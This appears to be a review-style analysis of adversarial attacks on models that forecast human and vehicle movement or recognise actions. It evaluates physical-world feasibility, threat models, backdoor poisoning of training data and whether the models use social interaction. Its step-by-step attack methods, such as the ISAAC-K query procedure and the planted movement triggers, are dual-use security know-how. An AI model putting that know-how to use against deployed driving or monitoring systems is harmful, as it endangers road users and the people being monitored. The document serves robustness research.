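Medina and Loh describe these tests as out-of-distribution, meaning that the inputs differ from the training data. That description seems right. Duan's team, for example, removed each body's overall rotation and position from the Human3.6M data before training, so the model had little chance to learn that the direction someone faces doesn't affect how they walk. Its failure is a real mistake, but it shows a gap in training more than a weakness that only a carefully chosen perturbation can find.

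Medina and Loh also ran gradient attacks. With a budget of one thousandth of the body's vertical extent, the average error rose by 94% for the siMLPe model but only 1% for MotionMixer. They conclude that MotionMixer is the most robust, but the attack changed its input by only 0.02 on average, compared with 1.1 for siMLPe. The DeepFool attack, which changed MotionMixer's input by 2.6, raised its error by 43%, the largest increase of the six.

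Rotating two people preserves their movement only if both turn together. If the actor alone turns by 90 degrees, the actor's body moves exactly as before, but the hand now reaches towards someone else or nobody. This change would satisfy every constraint on bones and smoothness, even though the right reaction is different.

### A future the car can no longer reach

Most attacks on trajectory models alter the past trajectory and then measure how far the forecast is from the recorded future. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) argue in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* that this comparison can count a correct forecast as an error.

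One example is a driver who plans to turn left across the path of a self-driving car and wants to hide this from the car's prediction model. The attack alters the driver's approach until the model no longer predicts a left turn. But a car that had really driven the altered approach might be going too fast, or be in the wrong place, to turn left. The model's forecast would then be correct, because the left turn in the original recording would no longer be possible.

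Suppose a car's altered past ends 0.8 metres to one side of its real position, and the next recorded position comes 0.1 seconds later. To rejoin the recorded path by then, the car would have to move sideways at 8 metres per second. Duan and colleagues warn that a strong attack on body movements can likewise shift the last observed pose so far that the recorded future no longer follows from it.

Schumann and colleagues' remedy is to alter the past and the future together. As in AdvDO, they change the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions, but they continue the same drive through the forecast period. Each altered past position must stay within 0.9 metres of the real one, which keeps a car of normal width in its lane. Each altered future position must stay within 0.9 metres of the recorded path, though the car may reach it earlier or later. They enforce both limits with a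 penalty:

−ln(0.9 − d)

Here *d* is the distance in metres. The penalty grows without bound as *d* approaches 0.9, so the search stays inside the limit. The search produces a complete, drivable left turn that begins with the altered approach.

The team tested this on Trajectron++ with 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator. The model used 1.2 seconds of movement to predict the next 1.2 seconds. The team designed all of these attacks to raise the model's average displacement error (ADE).

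| What the attack altered | ADE | Largest shift, on average | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | – | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions | 4.05 m | 0.77 m | 53 m/s² |
| Past positions, with Zhang and colleagues' limits | 3.07 m | 0.71 m | 49 m/s² |
| Past controls | 1.03 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Past and future controls | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Both attacks on positions produce accelerations around five times that of gravity, which no ordinary car can reach. The limits from the 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues did little to prevent this, partly because they depend on the data, and the simulator recordings include crashes. Much of the error in these rows therefore comes from inputs that could never occur.

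The fall from 1.03 to 0.25 metres overstates the effect of ruling out unreachable futures. Under the same limits on past and future, an attack aimed at the final position produced an ADE of 0.58 metres. The attack aimed at the ADE should have found an error at least that large, so its search must have missed larger errors. When the attack targets the final position in both cases, the new limits roughly halve the error it adds, from 0.94 to 0.47 metres. Some of that reduction comes from weakening the attack, because the new limits also leave less room to alter the past.

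The repair is also incomplete because the team still measured error against the recorded future, not the altered one that the car could drive. The two can be up to 0.9 metres apart, so a forecast that matched the altered future exactly could still be counted as wrong by half a metre.

Altering both parts can also produce the hidden collisions described earlier. In about 72% of cases, the attack on the car's controls found a future in which that car hit the self-driving car, while the forecast stayed about as close to the original turn as before. The past positions moved by at most 5 to 7 centimetres on average. This is a serious danger, but only weak evidence that the model made a mistake. The past was almost unchanged, and no model could predict from the approach alone that a driver will decide to cause a crash after the forecast.

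S-ATTack and Koren's attack largely avoid the problem of unreachable futures, because neither measures success against the recorded future.

### When a small change carries meaning

An altered movement may no longer mean the same thing, even if it is physically possible and leads to a reachable future. People read each other's intentions from small cues. A pedestrian who shortens a step at the kerb may be letting a car go first, and someone who leans back from an outstretched hand may not want to shake it. A model that changes its forecast in response to such a cue could be working correctly.

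The usual perturbation budgets are large enough to change how a movement looks to an observer. S-ATTack may move a pedestrian's last recorded position back by 20 centimetres, which can lower the apparent speed over the final step from 1.3 to 0.8 metres per second. A driver could well see that as hesitation.

Requiring attacks to look natural strengthens the objection. Jitter of a few millimetres has no social meaning, so a model that responds to it is making a mistake. But an attack that has to be smooth and physically possible is more likely to produce a lean, a pause or a shift of weight, which are changes that people attend to.

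In one of CIASA's examples, the attack altered only the legs of a person doing "cheer up", and the classifier then labelled the movement "kicking". Liu and colleagues argue that the change is hard to notice because viewers watch the arms when someone cheers. But the attack could change each coordinate of the feet by up to 0.25, which by the team's conversion is more than half the person's height. Even if the unit is metres, that is 25 centimetres. Someone who swings a foot that far while cheering may really be kicking.

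The best reply to the objection that an altered movement is a different movement is that some predictions are wrong either way. Real pedestrians almost never come within 0.2 metres of each other, so a forecast of a collision is poor even if the alteration looks like hesitation. This argument works well for S-ATTack, which tries to make models forecast collisions, but less well for predictions of lane changes, braking or giving way, where both the original and the new forecast describe ordinary behaviour.

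It may not work for a robot that answers a handshake with a punch, because Koren's altered handshake may have looked like someone recoiling from a blow. If so, a punch was the correct output for a model trained on both sides of each exchange, though it would be bad behaviour for a robot.

Comparing models helps a little in judging whether an alteration changes a movement's meaning. If a lean changes the meaning, good models should all respond to it, so a perturbation that affects only one model is more likely to exploit a quirk of that model. A perturbation that transfers to other models is harder to interpret, because the models may share a defect or may all be responding to a real cue.

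The objection also matters less when someone tampers with the record. If the pedestrian never shortened that step, a forecast based on the shorter step is wrong about the pedestrian, even if it would be reasonable for someone who had moved that way. The attack has still succeeded, though it doesn't show that the model is poor at predicting how people behave.

### Asking observers the right question

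The closest test of meaning in these experiments uses a classifier instead of people. One of the models Duan attacked outputs both a forecast and the name of the activity. At the smallest budget, the forecast error rose by 26% to 126%, but the model changed its label for only 1% to 4% of the activities it had named correctly. This suggests that the attack left the general activity unchanged. However, the model named only about 60% of the Human3.6M activities correctly before the attack, and a label such as "walking" doesn't indicate whether the walker is about to give way.

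To decide whether a particular altered movement is still the same movement, researchers would have to show it to people and ask what they expect to happen next. Koren's team asked judges about the predicted reactions but not about the altered inputs. A fairer test would stop the animation where the model makes its prediction and show it from the position of the person whose reaction is being predicted, since a change in depth is hard to see from the front. Each viewer would see only one version of a movement, without knowing whether it had been altered, and would say what the person is doing and how they would respond to it. For comparison, other viewers would see the original, a version with random shifts of the same size, or a real example of the movement that the attack imitates.

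If viewers expect the same outcome from the original and altered movements but the model's prediction switches, the model is wrong. If viewers' expectations shift in the same direction as the prediction, the attack has changed the movement and the model may be right. Viewers might also split, with half expecting a handshake and half expecting the person to back away. A good model should then give weight to both outcomes, and a model that switches to confidently predicting a punch is still wrong.

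Such a test can be small. If 90 of 100 viewers recognise a handshake in the original and only 75 of another 100 recognise it in the altered version, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers should ask separately whether the movement looks odd, because a handshake can be shaky but recognisable, or altered into a different movement that still looks natural. If a person could carry out the attack with their own body, the more direct test is to have an actor perform the altered movement in front of a partner and record what the partner does.

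## Who could carry out such an attack, and by what route?

Most of the attacks described so far change numbers in a file. A real attacker would have to get those changes into a working system, for example by breaking into a data connection, misleading a sensor, corrupting the training data or moving in an unusual way. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) groups attacks on trajectory planning by whether they disturb the perception inputs, the prediction model or the planner, not by who could carry them out.

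### What the attacker wants, knows, can touch and must hide

Security researchers usually begin with a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker. For models of human movement, these assumptions cover what the attacker wants, knows and can tamper with, and what they must keep hidden.

The attacker's goal determines how much control they need over the model's output. In *Bones of Contention*, Cao, Ye and colleagues (2025) imagine someone who wants a monitoring system to miss a fall in a care home, so almost any harmless label will do. In *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who kicks someone in front of a surveillance camera and wants the software to label the kick "drinking water", which requires a targeted attack. Lou and colleagues suggest that someone attacking a self-driving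 car might want to hurt a particular person, damage a competitor's reputation for safety or cause traffic jams.

Researchers disagree about what an attacker is likely to know. Zheng, Liu and colleagues assume full access to the model. They argue that action recognition will probably run on the device or a local server, so an attacker could get the model from a device they own. Cao, Ye and colleagues assume that cameras send skeletons to a cloud service, where an attacker can only submit movements and read the most likely label. A local model seems to fit reaction prediction better, because a robot that has to return a handshake can't wait long for a remote server. Extracting the weights from a finished product may still be difficult.

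The attacker's level of access determines the route, which in turn affects who might notice the attack. A bystander sees only the movement, while an operator may see the video or the skeleton. People readily notice unnatural movement, as Chang and colleagues stress, but this helps only if someone is watching. Software can also check for attacks. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* notes that simple filters on acceleration and steering would catch the cruder attacks on vehicle forecasts.

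Hiding the change can also protect the attacker afterwards. Zheng, Liu and colleagues point out that an operator who reviews the recording and sees an ordinary movement may blame the software instead of the person.

### Changing the data on its way to the model

An attacker who controls the connection between a camera and a model can replace the recorded movement before it arrives. Cao, Ye and colleagues designed an attack for this situation, called ISAAC-K. It targets models that name an action, and it works like this:

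1. Use a freely available model to find the joints that matter most for recognising the action. For 3D skeletons, the team altered 18 of the 25 joints.
2. Give each coordinate of those joints a direction, up or down.
3. Find the smallest shift in these directions that changes the service's label, by trying a size and narrowing the range after each answer.
4. Reverse the directions of a whole block of coordinates, and keep the reversal if a smaller shift now works. Repeat with smaller blocks.

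Throughout the search, a repair step keeps each bone within 10% of its original length and smooths sudden changes in the perturbation between frames.

The team tested the attack on two large collections of Kinect recordings, NTU60 and NTU120. With 3D skeletons, it changed the label for 97% to 100% of movements on six graph networks and for 83% to 89% on two transformers. A successful attack took 20 to 75 queries on average. When the team used 2D skeletons and aimed for a chosen label, the attack succeeded only 19% to 31% of the time, so someone who wanted a punch to be labeled as a handshake would usually fail.

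The perturbations may not be small. The team allowed shifts of up to 0.4 but did not give a unit. If the coordinates are in metres, a joint could move 40 centimetres. If the team rescaled the coordinates to run from 0 to 1, which it describes as common practice, a joint could move 40% of the range.

Cao, Ye and colleagues asked 80 participants to choose between the original label for the altered movements and the model's wrong one, and 92.5% chose the original. This is good evidence that people could still recognize the broad action, although it doesn't show whether a subtler cue, such as hesitation, had changed.

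In another test, participants saw an original and an altered movement together and had to pick the real one. Only about 32% got it right. People who couldn't see any difference would be right about half the time, so a score this low suggests that participants did see a difference and tended to prefer the altered version. The team instead takes the result to mean that the attack confuses viewers.

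Timing is the main obstacle to attacking reaction prediction. ISAAC-K alters a finished movement, but a reaction model produces a new pose at every frame. The attacker would have to change each frame before the next one existed, with no time for dozens of queries in between. The attack described earlier on sensor data shared between cars avoids this problem by planning one step at a time, but it has done so only in simulation.

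The attacker also has to break into the connection, which encryption and authentication are meant to prevent. An attacker who succeeds may not need a subtle perturbation, because they could send a recording of a different movement. Small changes are useful mainly when somebody might compare the data with what really happened. Cao, Ye and colleagues did not intercept data from a working service, so their results measure how well the altered data fools research models but not how easily an attacker could deliver it.

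### Misleading the camera or the laser scanner

Skeletons often come from a pose estimator, a program that finds a person's joints in a picture. Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation*, altered video frames so that this program would put the joints in the wrong places. They measured the effect with a standard similarity score:

OKS = average over visible joints of exp( −d² / (2s²k²) )

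Here *d* is the distance between a joint's positions in the original and altered results, *s* is the person's size in the picture, and *k* is a constant for each type of joint. A joint that hasn't moved contributes 1, one that has moved by *s* × *k* contributes about 0.61, and one that has moved very far contributes almost nothing.

The attack starts with a noisy version of the frame. In each of 15 rounds, it tries up to 30 random variations of the current version and keeps the one with the lowest similarity score. It then uses the result as the starting point for the next frame. This can take 902 queries per frame, or about 54,000 for a two-second clip at 30 frames per second.

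Mroczek and Kepski passed the resulting poses to a model that names the action, to see whether the errors mattered. They compared the attack with random noise that used the same number of queries.

| Pose estimator | Action accuracy, original video | After the attack | After random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 72.9% | 78.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.5% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.8% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
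| YOLO-Pose S | 71.7% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

The attack lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points. For the two YOLO models, random noise accounts for roughly half of the drop or more, so the search lowered accuracy by only 3 to 7 points more than noise did.

Much of the remaining effect comes from the software failing to find the person. With ResNet-50, a separate detector first draws a box around the person, and the attack raised the number of missed detections from about 5 to 16 per video. When the researchers supplied the boxes from the unaltered frames, the average loss of similarity shrank from 0.132 to 0.054. Hiding a person from the detector for a few frames could disrupt a robot, but it gives the attacker little control over which reaction the model predicts.

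This attack also requires access to the video, so it is another way of changing data, one step earlier. Mroczek and Kepski leave physical tests to later work. *Unveiling Hidden Vulnerabilities in Digital Human Generation via Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also lacks physical tests. Li, Jin and colleagues altered images to mislead programs that reconstruct a person's body, hands and face in 3D. They call their method the Tangible Attack, but they tested it on image collections. It raised the reconstruction error by about 17% on average and 41% at most.

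Lou and colleagues tested their attack with a real sensor. They put ordinary objects near a parked car, which disturbed the readings of a passing car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The passing car's software got the parked car's position and heading wrong, and its prediction model forecast that the parked car would pull out.

The team drove a test car past the scene at 5 and 10 kilometres per hour. In 18 of 20 trials, the attack changed the car's planned path by more than 1 metre on average. Randomly placed objects never did this, and a simpler search for good places worked in 6 of 10 trials. The attack was fairly sensitive to small errors. Its success fell to 3 of 5 trials when the team moved the objects slightly and to 1 of 5 when it moved them further. When the car drove a little to one side of the expected line, the attack worked in 2 or 3 of 5 trials, depending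 on the side.

In these trials, the team recorded sensor data during each drive and fed it to the driving software afterwards, so the dangerous manoeuvres existed only as computed plans and the car did not brake by itself. The attacker needed full knowledge of the car's software and had to drive a lidar-equipped car past the scene beforehand. In tests on the nuScenes recordings, up to 63% of the attacked forecasts crossed the car's planned path. This fell to at most 31% when the attacker prepared the attack on a different prediction model.

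A mistake by one part of the software may not affect how the car drives. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated pedestrians wearing patterned clothing that an object detector mistakes for a stop sign. A single pedestrian could cause this mistake but never made the car stop in ten runs. Two pedestrians standing together also failed to stop it. When the two walked along with the car, it came to a full stop in up to half the runs.

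The team's explanation is that a driving system combines information over time, so a brief error usually fades before it affects the car. The walkers kept the pattern in view for longer. This attack was carried out only in a simulator and doesn't involve movement prediction, but the explanation probably applies to forecasts too. Zhang and colleagues likewise found it harder to mislead a series of vehicle forecasts than a single one.

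### Planting a trigger in the training data

A backdoor is a hidden association that an attacker puts into a model by tampering with its training data. The attacker adds examples in which an unusual pattern, the trigger, always comes with a chosen output. After training, the model works normally until someone produces the trigger.

In *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) used nodding, bending sideways and crossing the hands in front of the body as triggers. They edited these movements into a small share of the training recordings and changed the labels to a chosen action, such as "drink water". The models then tended to give that label to any action that included the trigger.

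People cannot repeat a movement exactly, so the team varied the trigger's duration and size across the training examples. The attacker therefore doesn't have to place each joint precisely. The attacker also doesn't need to know which model the victim will train.

The team then filmed people performing the triggers in front of a Kinect camera. With 2% of the training data altered, the success rate was 86% to 95% for bending sideways, 82% to 93% for crossing the hands and 50% to 80% for nodding.

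The paper also has results for bending sideways in both edited recordings and real performances, so the two can be compared. The figures below are success rates on the NTU60 actions.

| Model | Edited, 1% of data altered | Performed, 1% | Edited, 2% of data altered | Performed, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperformer | 88.4% | 81.6% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| CTR-GCN | 85.7% | 69.8% | 89.9% | 88.7% |
| INFO-GCN | 92.5% | 77.8% | 99.2% | 90.0% |

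When real people performed the trigger, the attack's success rate fell by 7 to 16 percentage points if the attacker had altered 1% of the data, but by only 1 to 9 points at 2%. A strongly trained trigger seems to work quite well despite differences in how people perform it.

These results are for models that classify actions, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a reaction model. In the small SBU collection that Koren's team used, 2% of the recordings is only six. An attacker might easily slip in six recordings, but they might be too few for a model to learn a reliable trigger.

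Two groups have planted backdoors in models that forecast vehicle paths. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, one group (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) altered a car's past path in the training data and paired it with a dangerous future path, such as a turn towards the self-driving car. Such a turn would look wrong on a straight road, so they also bent the road on the map.

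The attacker altered 5% of the training data and prepared the attack on a different model from the victim's. In about 74% to 93% of cases, the trigger raised the forecast error by at least 1 metre compared with a clean model. The attack was still fairly effective when the attacker had access to only half the training data. But with one combination of models, the average error on ordinary traffic rose from 0.95 to 2.09 metres, which a developer would probably notice.

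*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) used a braking car as the trigger to make the model forecast that a different car would brake or turn right. A car's position alone worked badly as a trigger, because ordinary traffic often has a car in the same place without the planted response. Braking alone also worked badly. Combining the two was much more effective, even when the braking car was behind the one whose path the model was predicting.

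With 5% of the data altered, the trigger increased the average distance between the forecast and the car's true path to 6.7 metres when the planted response was braking and 4.6 metres when it was a right turn, compared with 3.5 metres without a backdoor. The team did not test the trigger by driving it on a road. It says at one point that an attacker could perform the combined trigger with their own car, but concludes that the trigger is hard to execute in practice.

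All these backdoors require the attacker to get altered recordings into the training set and past anyone who checks it. Developers who collect and inspect their own data are harder targets than those who rely on outside sources. Messaoud and colleagues estimate that an inspector who first sorted the recordings into groups would have a 99% chance of finding one of their planted responses by checking fewer than 200 recordings.

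A successful backdoor is also weaker evidence about human movement than an ordinary attack, because the model learned a false rule from tampered data. Its failure doesn't show that a model trained on clean data would react to the same nod or bend.

### Moving one's own body

The remaining route needs no access to the victim's data. The attacker moves in a way that the model will misinterpret, as the intruders and the train passenger do in Koren's imagined encounters.

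Zheng, Liu and colleagues require that a person be able to reproduce the altered movement. Their attack keeps bone lengths roughly constant, allows only small changes in joint angles and limits the speed of the motion. It fooled two action classifiers up to 100% of the time and almost never broke these limits. The limits rule out many impossible movements, but the tests used edited recordings, so they don't show whether a person could perform the remaining movements precisely enough for the attack to work.

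The attack requires considerable precision. At 15 frames per second, Koren's attack can make 225 separate depth changes every second. If a budget of 0.3 is about 38 centimetres, as estimated earlier, a joint crossing its full allowed range between two frames must move about 77 centimetres in a fifteenth of a second. That is more than 11 metres per second, on top of the original movement. The loss penalises such jumps but doesn't rule them out. The joints are also connected, so moving the elbow moves the wrist.

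Pedestrian attacks look easier to perform, because Saadatnejad and colleagues change only two coordinates at each recorded position. But the team argues that these shifts are smaller than the average error of good tracking systems. If so, tracking error would obscure the pattern even if a pedestrian placed every step perfectly, unless the error stayed nearly the same from one position to the next. Other pedestrians would also see the altered walk and might respond to it, whereas the attack leaves their recorded paths unchanged.

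Such an attack is probably most feasible in driving, since a driver has only to steer, accelerate and brake. Zhang and colleagues argue that a real car could follow their altered paths, and that a small share of normal driving already has the same pattern. Lou and colleagues are more sceptical, because they think a driver would struggle to follow a precomputed path accurately and that the attack depends on guessing the other car's speed. None of the vehicle studies had a driver follow such a path on a road.

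Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether people can perform a joint-by-joint perturbation. Zheng, Yu and colleagues did not need people to do this, because they trained the model to respond to an easy movement. Their results show that people can nod or bend well enough to trigger that response, but the attacker chose the movement before the model was trained. An attacker facing a model that hasn't been tampered with has to find a movement that already works on it.

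An attacker can avoid needing any knowledge of the model, or sending it any queries, by making changes so large and simple that precision hardly matters. Cao, Ye and colleagues replaced the legs in a recording, so that someone who had been standing while drinking water, for instance, was shown sitting, crouching or kneeling, with the arms still making the same movement. This changed the model's label about 20% of the time, ranging from 5% to 37% depending on the model and the pose.

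Most people could drink while kneeling, so this seems a more realistic attack than moving 15 joints by exact amounts. But the team pasted the legs in digitally, and a person who kneels will also hold their back and arms differently. The attacker also has little control over the result. When the team aimed for a chosen label, replacing the legs alone succeeded at most 14% of the time.

It may be possible to combine the two approaches. Lou's team searched for an attack that would work over a range of driving speeds, and an attacker could search in the same way for body movements that work even when performed imprecisely. Those movements would probably have to be larger, which would make them easier to notice and more likely to carry a different meaning.

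### How the routes compare

The success rates in this table measure different things, so they can't rank the routes by danger.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Measured success | Main obstacle | Tested outside a dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton data in transit | Control of the connection and tens of queries | 83–100% for any wrong label, 19–31% for a chosen one | Altering the movement before the model uses it | No |
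| Video before pose estimation | Control of the video and up to 902 queries per frame | Action accuracy falls by 6–14 points | Number of queries, little control over the output | No |
| Objects that disturb lidar | Full knowledge of the software and access to the roadside | Planned path changed in 18 of 20 trials | Small differences in position or driving line | Yes, with a real car's sensor, but the software ran afterwards |
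| Patterned clothing | A substitute detector and two cooperating walkers | Car stopped in up to 50% of runs | Keeping the pattern in view | Simulator only |
| Backdoor in an action classifier | Ability to alter 2% of the training data | 50–95% when people performed the trigger | Getting past data checks | Yes, with people and a Kinect |
| Backdoor in vehicle forecasts | Ability to alter 5% of the training data | About 74–93% in the stronger test | Getting past data checks, performing the trigger | No |
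| Exact changes to one's own movement | Usually full knowledge of the model | Up to 100% with edited recordings | Human precision and tracking error | No |
| A different leg position | None | About 20% with edited recordings | Little control over the output | No |

Only two of these attacks have worked with physical sensors. Lou's team made a real lidar give false information about a parked car, and Zheng, Yu and colleagues had people activate a backdoor that the team had already planted. Neither experiment involved a model that predicts a person's reaction, and neither tested a small perturbation that someone made with their own body.

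None of these papers describes a real attack on a model of human movement. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the papers report experiments and do not survey security incidents, and a victim could easily mistake a successful attack for an ordinary software error.

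## Why are the models fooled, and do they understand interaction at all?

A successful attack shows that a model can go wrong, but not why. The model may never have learned to use other people's movements, so that in effect it forecasts each person alone. It may use those movements, but too weakly to keep the predicted paths apart. Or it may handle ordinary encounters well and fail only on inputs unlike anything in its training data.

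Experiments can partly separate these possibilities. If a model ignores the neighbours, deleting them should not change its forecasts. A model that uses them weakly should shift its forecasts in the right direction but not far enough, even without an attacker. A model whose only problem is unfamiliar inputs should do well in ordinary encounters.

### How much do the neighbours contribute?

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, measured how much each part of the input reduces a model's forecast error. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the target person's own past path and each of the neighbours, and the winnings are the reduction in error. The contribution of member *i* is

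φ_i = average, over all orders of adding the members, of (error before adding *i* − error after adding *i*)

The team left out a neighbour by cutting the model's link between that neighbour and the target person. They left out the target's own past by replacing it with the record of someone standing still.

Suppose the inputs are the target's past and one neighbour. The error is 5 metres with neither input, 0.6 with the past alone, 4.8 with the neighbour alone and 0.5 with both. The neighbour reduces the error by 0.2 metres if added first and by 0.1 if added second, so its contribution is the average, 0.15. The past reduces it by 4.4 metres if added first and by 4.3 if added second, so its contribution is 4.35. The two contributions add up to the total reduction of 4.5 metres.

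The team took the contribution of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged it over all scenes. They also inserted random people from other scenes or moments, who should contribute nothing.

The neighbours' score was close to zero on ETH and UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset and nuScenes, and real neighbours contributed about as little as random ones. When every link to a neighbour was cut, the ADE of Trajectron++ on ETH and UCY rose only from 0.30 to 0.31 metres, and that of Social-STGCNN stayed at 0.45. Makansi and colleagues concluded that the models' forecasts on these benchmarks depend only on the target's own past.

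The same model designs did use interaction when the data contained more of it. On SportVU, which tracks basketball players and the ball, removing everyone else raised Trajectron++'s average error by 36% and its final error by 69%. PECNet's average error rose by 23%, but its final error did not change. PECNet predicts the end point first, so the other players seem to affect its predicted route but not its predicted destination.

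The method measures whether neighbours improve a forecast, not whether they change it, so the near-zero scores don't prove that the pedestrian models ignore neighbours. Neighbours who move the forecast closer to the truth in half the scenes and further away in the other half can score zero. Interactions are also rare. If neighbours matter in one scene out of fifty and reduce the error there by half a metre, the average error falls by only a centimetre, which is the difference found for Trajectron++.

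The target's past movement may also contain much of the social information. Someone avoiding a stranger has often begun to veer before the forecast starts, so a model can continue the curve without using the stranger's position. This would work well on ordinary recordings but badly when an attacker alters the curve.

At least one later pedestrian model seems to gain more from neighbours. The model in *Who Walks With You Matters* (Zou, Wong and colleagues, 2024) has separate parts for companions and strangers, and the team reports that disabling both raised the final error by up to 58.6%. Disabling only the part for companions raised the error even more, and the team suspects this is because the model then takes only strangers into account.

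### Do predicted neighbours step aside?

S-ATTack provides more direct evidence, because the attacker changes one person's path and can see how the model changes everyone else's. Normally the attack recalculates all the forecasts after each small change. In one test, Saadatnejad and colleagues instead planned the attack as if the neighbours' forecasts were fixed. When the full model processed the altered path, the neighbours' forecasts moved out of the way and the planned collision did not happen.

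A model that forecasts each person alone could not have done this. However, the team shows only one scene. In another scene, D-Pool and Social Attention moved the neighbours' forecasts in response to the attack, but Social-LSTM did not. The attack produced a collision in all three models. Some models have evidently learned to avoid collisions, but not well enough to stop an attack that takes their response into account.

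The models also perform poorly without an attacker. Saadatnejad and colleagues set up encounters between two pedestrians whose paths would cross at a chosen future step, and ran each one 1,000 times with slight random noise. D-Pool and Social-LSTM often predicted a collision. In the illustrated encounter, Social Forces predicted that one pedestrian would slow in time to avoid the other, while Social-LSTM predicted a collision.

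The collision rate did not fall steadily as the crossing point moved later, although a later crossing gives the pedestrians more time to adjust and should lead to fewer collisions. The models did particularly badly at some of the middle steps. These encounters were artificial and may have looked unlike the training data, but they needed no carefully chosen perturbation, so it is hard to blame the failures on the attack alone.

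### The weight of the last position

Saadatnejad and colleagues also added random noise of less than 0.2 metres to one recorded position at a time. Noise in the last position changed the forecast most, and S-ATTack's perturbations tended to be largest near the end of the record.

Later work found similar results in other models. *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024) reports that most of Trajectron++ and AgentFormer's sensitivity to past movement comes from the latest position and velocity. *TrajPAC* (2023), which presents a method for checking the robustness of pedestrian models, found that recent steps were more likely to be critical and that the critical path was often the target's own.

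Some of this is unavoidable. Trajectron++ starts its forecast from the latest position and velocity, and AgentFormer uses them to convert its output back to positions on the map, so an error in either causes an error in the forecast. Even a rule that extends the last step in a straight line would magnify such an error, as in the earlier 4-centimetre example, and would ignore everything before the last two positions.

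A model's heavy reliance on the last position is weak evidence that it lacks social understanding, because that position is the most informative one. But this reliance explains how an attacker can change a forecast so much by altering so few numbers. Any response the model has learned for the neighbours then has to compensate for a large change in the attacked person's predicted path.

*TrajPAC* also found that models can depend on surprising neighbours. In one scene, MemoNet's predictions depended most on neighbours walking towards the target, while Trajectron++'s predictions depended most on neighbours walking away.

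### Deleting road users who should not matter

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models that forecast a car's path depend on irrelevant road users. Five people watched each 20-second recording from Waymo's self-driving cars and marked every road user who might influence the car. The team counted a road user as relevant if even one person had marked it, and on average only 13% were relevant. They then deleted all the others and had the models forecast the car's path again.

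The models output six possible paths, and the team scored the one closest to the truth. In most scenes, deleting the irrelevant road users changed the error of this path by at most 0.1 metres. In some it changed by more than 1 metre, and occasionally by as much as 8. (These are changes in error, so the forecasts themselves may have moved further.)

The overall average hides most of the effect of removing irrelevant road users. The average error of one model, MultiPath++, rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, but its error in a typical scene changed by 0.141 metres, up or down. Its forecast improved in 43% of scenes.

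Deleting relevant road users changed the error by 0.145 metres on average across the models, compared with 0.051 metres for deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. The difference suggests that the models do not ignore other road users.

In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object that some of the "irrelevant" road users do matter. Roelofs's team did not expect people to mark indirect influences, such as the first car in a queue, whose braking eventually affects the self-driving car. Deleting many such road users at once could change what a real driver would do, so some of the models' sensitivity to these deletions may be correct.

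To measure influence properly, Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of 8 to 18 people and reran each scene with one person missing. The change in another person's path is the missing person's true effect, which they compared with the effect that six models predicted. The average error in the predicted effect was 0.02 to 0.05 for people with no real influence, 0.33 to 0.72 for those with direct influence, and 0.35 to 0.72 for those with indirect influence.

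The low figures are not impressive by themselves, because a model that ignored everyone would score a perfect zero on people with no influence. AutoBots, one of the best of the six models, usually responded to influential people but underestimated their effect, especially when it was indirect. This is the clearest evidence of weak learning, because the true effects are known in the simulation. However, the simulated people follow a simple avoidance rule, and real people are harder to predict.

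### What current vehicle models use

The most direct update to this work is *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, April 2026), which calculated Shapley values for individual neighbours in recent models that forecast vehicle paths. It then compared forecasts made with all the neighbours, with only those that had reduced the error, and with none. The table shows average displacement errors in metres for the best of several predicted paths.

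| Model | Recordings | All neighbours | Only helpful neighbours | No neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo, interactive scenes | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Removing all neighbours raised the error by 6% to 8% on nuScenes and by 24% to 28% on the Waymo recordings. These models clearly use information about other road users, although the error may have risen partly because an empty road is unusual.

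Jost and colleagues emphasise that many neighbours make the forecast worse and nearly cancel out the helpful ones. That describes the nuScenes models fairly well, but for MTR and EDA the harmful neighbours added less than 1% to the error. The team also needed the true future to tell helpful neighbours from harmful ones. Even if each neighbour's effect were random, keeping only those that happened to help would lower the error, so the middle column of errors probably exaggerates the harm from the others.

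More worryingly, when the team trained QEANet five times on the same data with different random seeds, the neighbours that were helpful varied between the five copies almost as much as chance would predict, though each copy was consistent from one run to the next. In MTR, the neighbours that Roelofs's labellers had marked as relevant were only slightly more likely than others to improve the forecast.

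Deleting the relevant road users changed MTR's error by 62% on average, compared with 13% for the irrelevant ones. So the model responds strongly to the road users who matter, but its response often doesn't improve the forecast.

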